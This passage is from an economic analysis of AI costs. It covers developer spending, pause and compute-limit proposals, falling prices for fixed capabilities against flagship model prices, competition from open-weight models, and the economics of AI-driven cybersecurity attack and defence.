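Much of the recent rise in total spending therefore looks like a response to demand. Rivalry probably has a stronger effect on research spending and on how soon each developer starts its next training run. Z.ai and MiniMax spend far more on research than they earn in revenue. They may be spending to keep up with rivals or investing in future sales, but it isn't possible to tell which from their accounts.

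Long-term contracts make the spending harder to reverse. Anthropic's commitments are about eleven times its yearly revenue, which was $81 billion at its October rate. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its revenue is "primarily consumption-based" and that much of it has no long-term contract. Those customers can leave at short notice, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing.

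### What would a ceiling or a pause do?

If governments froze every developer's training budget at today's level, chips would still improve. If they kept improving 1.49-fold a year, the same money would buy ten times the computation after about six years, compared with less than a year and a half on the fivefold trend. Better algorithms would add to these gains, so on Kaplan's account frontier progress would slow less than Epoch's emphasis on scale implies.

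A limit on one part of development can also push spending into another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits that depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objected that limiting this measure alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his example of three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

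Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing that goes to research on making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. The limit covers experiments as well as final runs, so it avoids the gap in a limit on single runs. A company could still buy as many chips as its customers would pay for, so its total spending might keep rising even under a strict limit on research.

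Anthropic tried a modest pause on its own. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though he considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

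The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the six-week delay will have little effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so better methods will be ready when the run begins. The group expects a larger effect from a rule that makes companies wait before using each new model for research on the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The group estimates that keeping this wait in place while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends making law, would delay it by about two months.

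The estimates depend on a model of how AI speeds up research, and the group describes them as very uncertain. But the gap between six weeks and a few days makes sense if experiments, rather than the final training run, limit the speed of progress.

The delay probably saved Anthropic little money either. At its third-quarter rate, the company's computing costs about $760 million a week, or $4.6 billion over six weeks, and most of the chips can serve customers or run experiments during the delay. A longer pause by one company would also give its rivals a lead. Tullock's contest suggests that a joint limit could save all of them money if someone could enforce it. Lifland and his colleagues argue that an American agreement would not be enough, because making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China.

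## Is it getting cheaper to use AI?

Users pay far less each year for the same performance, even as developers spend more to build and improve their models. One careful estimate is that the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and other estimates are much higher. Prices for the newest models have fallen much less. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2021, and in November 2026 the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI still cost $40 per million output tokens.

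### Following the price of a fixed capability

To build a fixed-capability price series, a researcher chooses a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fits a line to the logarithm of the price over time. The slope gives the yearly rate of price change.

In March 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge, science, mathematics or coding. One, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 33 percent of the questions correctly. The table lists later models that did at least as well for less money. Prices are per million tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token.

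| Date | Cheapest model | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33 percent |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50 percent |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36 percent |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33 percent |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39 percent |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53 percent |

A line fitted to the natural logarithms of these six prices has a slope of about −3.7 a year, so the price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell about 40-fold a year (*e*^3.7 ≈ 40). The first and last prices alone give a slower rate of about 27-fold a year, based on a 312-fold fall over 21 months.

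The price fell in jumps that the line smooths over. Between late February and early May 2024 it went from $6.00 to $0.13, a 46-fold drop in under eleven weeks. Over the next seven months it fell by only a cent, although the new cheapest model was much better than the one it replaced. A series with a fixed threshold doesn't capture that improvement. GPT-4's score is also a low threshold, since guessing among four answers would get 25 percent.

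### How fast has the price fallen?

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and score. The slowest fall was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a coding test, where the price went from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price went from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months.

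The 900-fold annual price drop extrapolates from an actual drop of about 62-fold over less than a year. The estimate depends heavily on Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. Without it, the remaining three prices give a drop of about 30-fold a year. Epoch AI itself notes that the fastest drops were the most recent and may not last.

Costs have fallen similarly for difficult coding tasks. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, in which a model writes code and revises it over five attempts. Matching the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on this benchmark cost about $0.60 per task at first and about $0.0014 two years later. Across all score levels, the cost halved roughly every two months, a 64-fold fall per year. Different ways of fitting the trend give halving times of 1.7 to 2.4 months, or yearly falls of about 146-fold to 33-fold. The calculation uses 2025 prices for some older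 open-weight models, which may have cost more when they were new.

Gundlach and colleagues got much lower figures by measuring something slightly different. They collected old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model had used on three benchmarks. Multiplying the two gave the cost of running a whole benchmark. They then fitted

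ln(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + *a* × ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *b* × time

where *s* is the share of correct answers and *b* measures how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. The transformation of *s* reflects how much harder it is to improve near the top. Moving from 90 to 95 percent counts for almost four times as much as moving from 50 to 55. This is a hedonic regression, like the one that IDA used for fighter aircraft, with the test score in place of weight and speed. The constant-quality price of fighters rose by 1.4 to 2.7 percent a year in real terms, while for AI it fell several-fold.

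The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible buyer would not choose it. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The 90 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9 respectively. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, the estimated fall is 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 observations the interval includes the possibility that costs rose.

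Gundlach and colleagues also split the fall in costs into three factors that multiply together: shrinking margins, cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress. They estimate the effect of shrinking margins from how much faster costs fell among all models than among open-weight ones. They then divide the open-weight rate by the yearly gain from cheaper hardware, about 1.4-fold, and credit the rest to algorithmic progress.

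| Yearly fall, as a factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Better methods therefore account for about a threefold fall a year on both tests, while the contribution of margins varies a lot. The threefold figure depends on which models are included, though. When the regression covers every open-weight model, not only those that set a new record for price or score, the cost of a given GPQA score falls just 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain. The typical new open-weight model was hardly better value on this test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers often aim for other qualities, such as speed or skill at tasks the benchmark leaves out.

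### Why the estimates differ

Measures of AI prices differ most in whether they track the price of a token or the cost of completing a benchmark, since newer models often use more tokens. If the token price falls tenfold but a model uses four times as many tokens, Epoch AI's series would show a tenfold fall, while a series based on the cost of the benchmark would show a 2.5-fold fall.

A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more to run. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens on a set of tests, compared with 92 million for Gemini 3 Pro, but cost $1,498 to test, compared with $1,201, because each of its tokens was more expensive.

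The choice of threshold matters almost as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the best GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the worst fell only 1.7-fold. A new capability is expensive at first because it needs a large model and only one or two companies sell it, so its price can fall a long way. An older capability already runs on a small model, at a price close to the cost of the hardware.

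The estimates also differ in period and coverage. Epoch AI's data go back to 2021 and include the industry's first price cuts, while Gundlach and colleagues start in 2024 and use nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Even similar methods can give different results. Gundlach and colleagues cite Erol and colleagues' estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

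In an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, which used a different knowledge test, the estimated price decline depended heavily on the statistical method. When they sorted open-weight models into bands by score and followed the cheapest in each band, the price fell about 12-fold a year. When they put all the models in one regression, it fell three- or fourfold. Input token prices also fell almost twice as fast as output token prices, so users who mainly want long answers have saved less than the averages suggest.

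Roodman's 2026 estimate that prices have fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 lies between the extremes. A forecaster who wants one number could reasonably assume a fall of about tenfold a year, with a faster rate for capabilities that are months old and a slower one for those already cheap.

### What does the best model cost?

The business professor Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, writes that the price of the newest capability "resets" instead of falling. His example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which launched in 2024 at the same $60 per million tokens that GPT-3 had cost. By then, models as good as GPT-3 cost about six cents per million.

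The match at $60 is partly a coincidence. GPT-3 charged that rate for input and output alike, while o1 charged it only for output and $15 for input. With three input tokens for every output token, o1 cost $26.25 per million, less than half as much as GPT-3. The same mix makes other leading models comparable:

| Date | Leading model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60.00 |
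| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 |
| September 2024 | o1 | $26.25 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $20.00 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | $16.00 |

The price of a leading model has fallen and then risen again, and is now about a quarter of what it was five years ago. That is an average fall of about 24 percent a year, much slower than the tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance.

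These prices are per token, and leading models have been using more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Some of the measured progress in AI came from spending more per answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast, though extra spending mattered much less for the mathematics and software tests.

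The trend has been less steady in 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines many benchmarks. It also reports the cost of running the index, averaged per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, a full run cost $9,940 with Anthropic's Fable 5, which ranked first, twice the $4,970 for its previous best model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score was 5.7 percent higher.

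Then the cost of the top score fell, rose and fell again. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 5 outperformed Fable 5 for less money, at $2.34 per task compared with $3.14 at the highest settings. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the new leader, Fable 5.1, at $3.76 per task. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied Fable 5.1 for about 40 percent of its cost, or about $1.50 per task. A few months can't overturn a trend measured over 19 months, but they show that competition can sometimes make even the best performance cheaper.

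Dollar figures from different versions of the index aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at $10.85 per task on a later version, almost three times its 1 September figure.

### How much a user pays depends on the settings

Buyers can choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and Fable 5.1 has five settings for this. The lowest used 13.1 million output tokens on the whole index and scored 58, while the highest used 143.7 million and scored 66. The step up to the highest setting was especially poor value, raising the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

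Agents reread the history of a job at every step, and developers charge less for input that is already stored, or "cached". Prices for cached input have fallen much faster than headline prices. The price per million cached tokens was $1 for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $0.20 for Fable 5.2.

Suppose an agent rereads ten million cached tokens during a job, takes in 500,000 new ones and writes 100,000. With Fable 5, at $1 per million cached tokens, $10 per million new input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the job costs $10 + $5 + $5 = $20. With Fable 5.2, at $0.20, $8 and $40, it costs $2 + $4 + $4 = $10. Both totals leave out the small charge for storing the tokens. The job's cost fell by half, although the prices of new input and output fell by only 20 percent. Such savings can disappear if a newer model uses more tokens. Fable 5.1 used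 about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, so its tasks cost 20 percent more even with the cheaper cache.

Each developer sells smaller models alongside its best one. The list prices below are per million tokens and come from the most recent announcement for each model.

| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 | November 2026 |
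| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | $1.50 | $7.50 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | September 2026 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash became cheaper to use in two ways. Google cut its token price and reported that it needed 17 percent fewer output tokens across the index, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini Flash prices as 3.6 uses 17% fewer output tokens*. Google's 65 percent saving on one software benchmark is a best case. Google later released more Flash models, and its new flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 60 on the index in November, close behind the leaders. Output from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much as output from GPT-6 Luna.

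### Nearly the best for a fifth of the price?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised nearly the intelligence of GPT-6 Astra for a fifth of the price. Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra. OpenAI limited the performance claim to agentic coding, computer use and professional work.

Independent tests support the view that AI is getting cheaper to use. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put Sol one point below Astra on the Intelligence Index. Counting the tokens each model used, Sol cost $0.72 per task, 22 percent of Astra's $3.26. On a separate index of coding agents, Sol at its second-highest setting scored one point above Astra for less than 15 percent of the cost. Oddly, Sol scored three points lower on that index at its highest setting.

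The comparison slightly overstates Sol's cost advantage because both models ran at their highest settings on the main index. If Astra behaves like Fable 5.1, its last point or two are by far the most expensive, and a buyer who would accept Sol's score could get it from Astra for less than $3.26. The cost gap at equal scores would then be smaller than advertised, though probably still large. An average over many tests can also hide tasks where Astra is much better.

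By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol had the same score as GPT-6 Astra for about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This was ten weeks after the first published results for Astra. If the cost kept falling to 15 percent of its previous level every ten weeks, it would fall more than 20,000-fold in a year. That is implausible, so rates calculated from a few months of data, including Epoch AI's 900-fold, are poor guides to the following year.

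OpenAI was selling Sol for less than its own flagship. This makes sense if some customers value the last few points of performance more than others do. Those who need the best model pay about five times as much for it, and without Sol the rest might switch to a rival's cheaper model.

### Competition pushes on both prices

Open-weight models do the most to lower the price of existing capabilities. They sell for little more than they cost to run, and developers of closed models with similar abilities have to lower their prices too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on an index of business strategy and operations tasks, but cost $3.48 per task, more than 100 times DeepSeek's $0.03. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in the comparison, cost between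 $0.26 and $0.58 per task.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same division in November 2025. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and moderate costs, while closed models had most of the highest scores. In the middle range of GPQA scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly but the price of open ones did not, which suggests that sellers of closed models were accepting lower profit margins.

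Watkins attributes the price falls to competition, increasingly from Chinese open-weight developers. The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues supports a more limited claim, since shrinking margins explain only part of the fall. But competition also determines who benefits from cheaper hardware and better methods, because a seller facing a free alternative has to pass on most of the savings that a seller without rivals could keep.

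Google seems to have responded to this pressure. In July, Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) described an industry shifting from winning benchmarks to offering the best model at the lowest price, as use of open models surged. In September, Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google had released four of its small Flash models in that time while its flagship was repeatedly delayed.

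A new capability has no open-weight equivalent for a while, so its developer can charge what customers will pay. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. Customers have kept buying more. VentureBeat's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash can slash enterprise AI costs* reports that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier and about 330 times as many as two years earlier. Watkins reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month.

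Chips are also scarce, and the rent for them rose in the first half of 2026. That gives developers a reason to charge most for the models that use the most computation. Anthropic also charges twice as much per token for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster, probably because fewer users can share each chip. Developers don't publish the cost of running individual models, so it's hard to tell how much of a flagship's price reflects scarce chips and how much is profit.

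Rivals have still pushed down the highest prices, however, despite demand and scarcity. On 9 November, two months after GPT-6 Astra had matched Fable 5.1 for much less money, Anthropic cut the price of its flagship by 20 percent, from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Within days OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, also 20 percent below its predecessor's. Better technology may explain part of both cuts. Anthropic said its new models generated tokens up to 30 percent faster, and OpenAI promised better results with fewer tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But identical prices in the same month look a lot like competition for the same customers.

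## Does it matter to have the best AI, or only a good one?

Some customers who pay flagship prices for AI need to outperform a rival. The value of a model to them depends on how it compares with what the rival uses, so a cheap model that matches last year's flagship does little for them. Others need a job done to a certain standard, and the price of AI that meets that standard falls every year. The same model often serves both groups.

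### Why a cheap equal of last year's model may not help

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company let only selected firms use it. Leicht (2026) argues in *Cut Off* that better efficiency may make Mythos's abilities very cheap within a year, but won't make Mythos 2 cheaper than Mythos. He is responding to people who expect falling prices to give everyone access to powerful AI. A bank whose attackers have the newer model gains little from cheap access to the older one.

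The price data support him on efficiency, since flagship prices have fallen far more slowly than the price of a given level of performance. But he believes that rivalry between firms, and between attackers and defenders, means "you not only need good enough AI, but the best AI". He doesn't defend this belief at length, and it would be wrong if leads were too brief to be worth much or if extra quality stopped helping beyond some level.

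### How long does a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that leads in AI don't last because knowledge spreads to rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept its methods secret. The release still showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

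Arbel and Tokson contrast this with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and unwritten know-how.

Even a short lead can be worth competing for. In Kirkpatrick's arms-race cycle, the spending never ends because the rival always catches up. Suppose a lead brings in $10 million a month, so that a four-month lead is worth $40 million and a ten-year lead $1.2 billion. In Tullock's contest with *r* = 1, two equal rivals would each spend a quarter of the prize, which is $10 million for the short lead and $300 million for the long one. But ten years contain thirty four-month leads, and if the rivals compete for every one, each still spends $300 million in total.

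Leaks make it much cheaper to come second. A developer willing to trail by four months can skip much of the research, and its customers can avoid paying the flagship price. How much the delay hurts those customers depends on what a rival with a better model could do to them in four months. A translation agency would hardly notice the delay, but it might matter to a company under attack.

Arbel and Tokson discuss one case in which a lead might last. An AI system good enough to improve itself could widen its owner's lead with every improvement. They doubt this would last, because returns to scale in AI tend to diminish, hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks, and rivals would catch up once their own systems reached the same stage. Still, developers already use their newest models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model this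 way makes sense only if the new model speeds up research more than the previous one does.

### Where good enough is enough

Arbel and Tokson also point out that many users care more about cost, speed, style or reliability than about having the smartest system. This gives an opening to Chinese developers who have had to economise on computation.

Even some weapons need only modest AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on small computers with about a fourteenth of the power of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. A model that only has to recognise military targets in camera images doesn't need a language model's wider abilities. But an enemy can make the task harder by disguising its vehicles, which can raise the level of AI needed.

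Extra computation also stops helping at some tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave models larger and larger budgets on several benchmarks. Every model reached a plateau on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Although extra computation beyond the plateau doesn't improve the same model's results, a better model might still give better answers.

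### Cybersecurity as a spending contest

AI competes against AI more directly in cybersecurity than in most other uses. An attacker looks for flaws the defender hasn't found, while the defender looks for the same flaws to fix them. Both can use the same models and buy more computation.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Performance was still improving at the token limit.

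AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a separate set of tests in which each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling.

This pattern determines how much an attacker should spend. Suppose the chance of success with *x* tokens is a constant plus *b* × ln *x*. One more token then raises the chance by *b*/*x*. If success is worth *V* and a token costs *c*, the attacker buys tokens until *bV*/*x* = *c*, and so

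*cx* = *bV*.

In the illustration, *b* is 0.25/ln 25, or 0.078, so an attacker who stands to gain $100,000 should spend about $7,800, whatever the price of a token. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the attacker buys ten times as many for the same total, and the success rate rises by 18 percentage points. Total spending in Tullock's contest doesn't depend on the price either. The formula for the attacker's spending holds only while the curve keeps rising.

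Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, compares cybersecurity to the system by which some cryptocurrencies reward whoever does the most computation. He argues that a defender must now spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them, and that cheaper tokens don't help because "the cost is fixed by the market value of an exploit". He expects companies to add a "hardening" stage after writing and reviewing software, in which AI hunts for flaws until the budget runs out. Companies that depend on the same open-source software can share this cost, but attackers also gain more from breaking software that many companies use.

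Breunig estimates that an attempt by Mythos costs $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. That is probably far too high, because agents mostly reread stored text, and sellers charge much less for that. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a British government estimate of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company, using one of the best public models of early 2026. A lower cost doesn't undermine Breunig's argument, which depends on how the two sides' spending compares.

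Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, replied that finding bugs isn't like proof of work. Enough computation always solves a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a program has a limited number of meaningful paths to explore. After many runs, the model's intelligence limits what it finds. His example is a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that comes from several flaws together. He found that weak models reported problems there without understanding how the flaws combined, and he expects somewhat stronger ones to report nothing. He concludes that "better models, and faster access to such models, will win".

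If Sanfilippo is right, the contest continues but depends on the quality of the models rather than the number of tokens used. A defender then couldn't make up for a weaker model by running it longer, which would strengthen Leicht's case for having the best one.

AISI's results suggest that better models gain more from extra spending. AISI measured how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. As the budget grows, the average cost of a success falls at first but then rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

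Open-weight models are catching up in this field too. In April only Mythos could finish the 32-step attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that by late July the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had finished it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had done so six or seven times. On a harder test with 41 tasks, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20, and Kimi K3 on none. A lead of three or four months therefore still makes a large difference against a difficult target, though ordinary customers would see a smaller gap because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards.

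AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so they exaggerate what an attacker could do to a well-run company. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to similar simulations. Without defenders, AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time. When Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker compromised none of its 15 machines. On a simulated company network, Opus 4.6 tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 percent. The better model usually won, but models that an organisation could run on its own hardware also defended competently against stronger attackers. A good model may therefore be enough for some defenders, at least on networks of this size.

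### Can a defender finish the job?

A defender who fixes a bug doesn't have to fix it again. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used this fact to work out what happens when both sides spend more. Their model counts zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker's effort *A* finds *A* of them at random, and the defender's effort *D* finds *D* of them, the expected number of zero-days is

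*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

This is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share that the defender missed. Neither side can find more than *N*. The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
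| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, cheaper computation for both sides helps the attacker, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, it helps the defender, who has then found most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the end of this process defensive saturation. They find that the pattern holds under more realistic assumptions, such as diminishing returns to effort. It also favours defenders more if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they used the same model.

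Saturation breaks an assumption behind Tullock's result, that outspending the other side always helps. In the table, doubling the attacker's effort adds 25 zero-days when the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, one when the defender has found 90, and none when the defender has found them all. At that point the attacker has no reason to spend anything, and the defender has no reason to keep looking. If finding each flaw costs $1,000, the whole job costs $100,000. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the job costs $10,000, and the defender keeps the saving.

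Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws to the software. But real software changes constantly, and *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that companies are adopting AI-written software from people with little programming skill. A defender therefore has to keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them, and has to pay for this every year, though the cost still falls with the price of computation.

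Sanfilippo's objection is harder to answer. Even after a defender has found every flaw that one model can find, a better model may find more. Searching until no new flaws turn up therefore works only if the defender's model is about as good as the attacker's.

A mathematical proof avoids this problem, because it can rule out flaws that nobody has found. Formal verification, which means proving that a program has some property and having a computer check the proof, used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in work with its partner Theorem, Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Programmers normally look for such bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers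 of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing checks only the inputs it tries, while a proof covers every input within its bounds. If the proof is correct, even an attacker with a better model can't violate the proven property within those bounds.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 starting points for tests, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor, which few servers use. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a proof holds only for its description of the program and of what the program should do. They argue that writing the right description becomes the hard part as AI makes proofs cheaper. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that verified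 systems can still have bugs.

Most break-ins don't require finding a subtle flaw. *Sovereign by necessity?* finds that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited default passwords, exposed services and systems whose owners hadn't installed available fixes. A fix protects only the systems where it is installed, so the spending contest over well-maintained software may gradually end, while neglected systems will stay cheap to attack, even with an ordinary model.

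Other kinds of defence may never saturate. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor works half the time and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles will score five hits on average, and 100 missiles will score 50. To be safe, the ship would have to fire so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better against a drone swarm, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

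### How far is AI like a fighter aircraft?

AI differs from fighters in three ways that have a large effect on cost, and resembles them in three others.

| | Fighter aircraft | AI models | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making another copy | Takes a factory and years of work | Costs almost nothing | Lowers the cost per user |
| Paying for development | Governments pay | Businesses and the public pay much of it | Lowers each buyer's share, raises total budgets |
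| Imitation by rivals | Can take decades | Often takes months | Lowers the price of existing capability |
| Suppliers | Few | Few at the frontier | Raises the price of the best |
| Development budgets | Rise with each generation | Rise quickly | Raises frontier cost |
| Buyers who need to outrank a rival | Most air forces | Some users | Raises frontier cost |

Because AI models are cheap to copy, they avoid the cycle in which higher prices shrink orders and smaller orders raise prices. A $6 billion development bill adds $40 million to the cost of each aircraft in an order of 150, but only $60 per person for a model with 100 million users. Adding a user requires no manufacturing, but it does add to the cost of running the model. Leicht objects to comparing AI with ordinary software because every additional user needs scarce chips.

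Civilian customers pay for research that a government would otherwise have to fund, so an army can buy a frontier model for far less than it would cost to develop one. But a larger market also makes having the best model more valuable, so developers can justify budgets that no defence ministry would approve for a single system. Cheap copying and civilian sales can therefore lower the cost per user while raising the cost of building the best model.

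Distillation pushes prices in two directions. Followers can train on a leader's answers and offer an existing capability cheaply, but this leaves the leader less time to earn back its research spending. Leicht doubts that developers can recover their costs in the six months before someone distils their model. Developers could respond by charging more at launch, spending less on research or restricting who may use the model.

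Having few suppliers is less of a problem for frontier AI than for fighter aircraft, at least for now. American air forces can choose between two makers of fighters, while buyers of frontier AI can choose among several developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut their highest prices in November 2026. If only two frontier developers remained, the price of the newest capability would probably rise first, because open-weight models would still hold down other prices.

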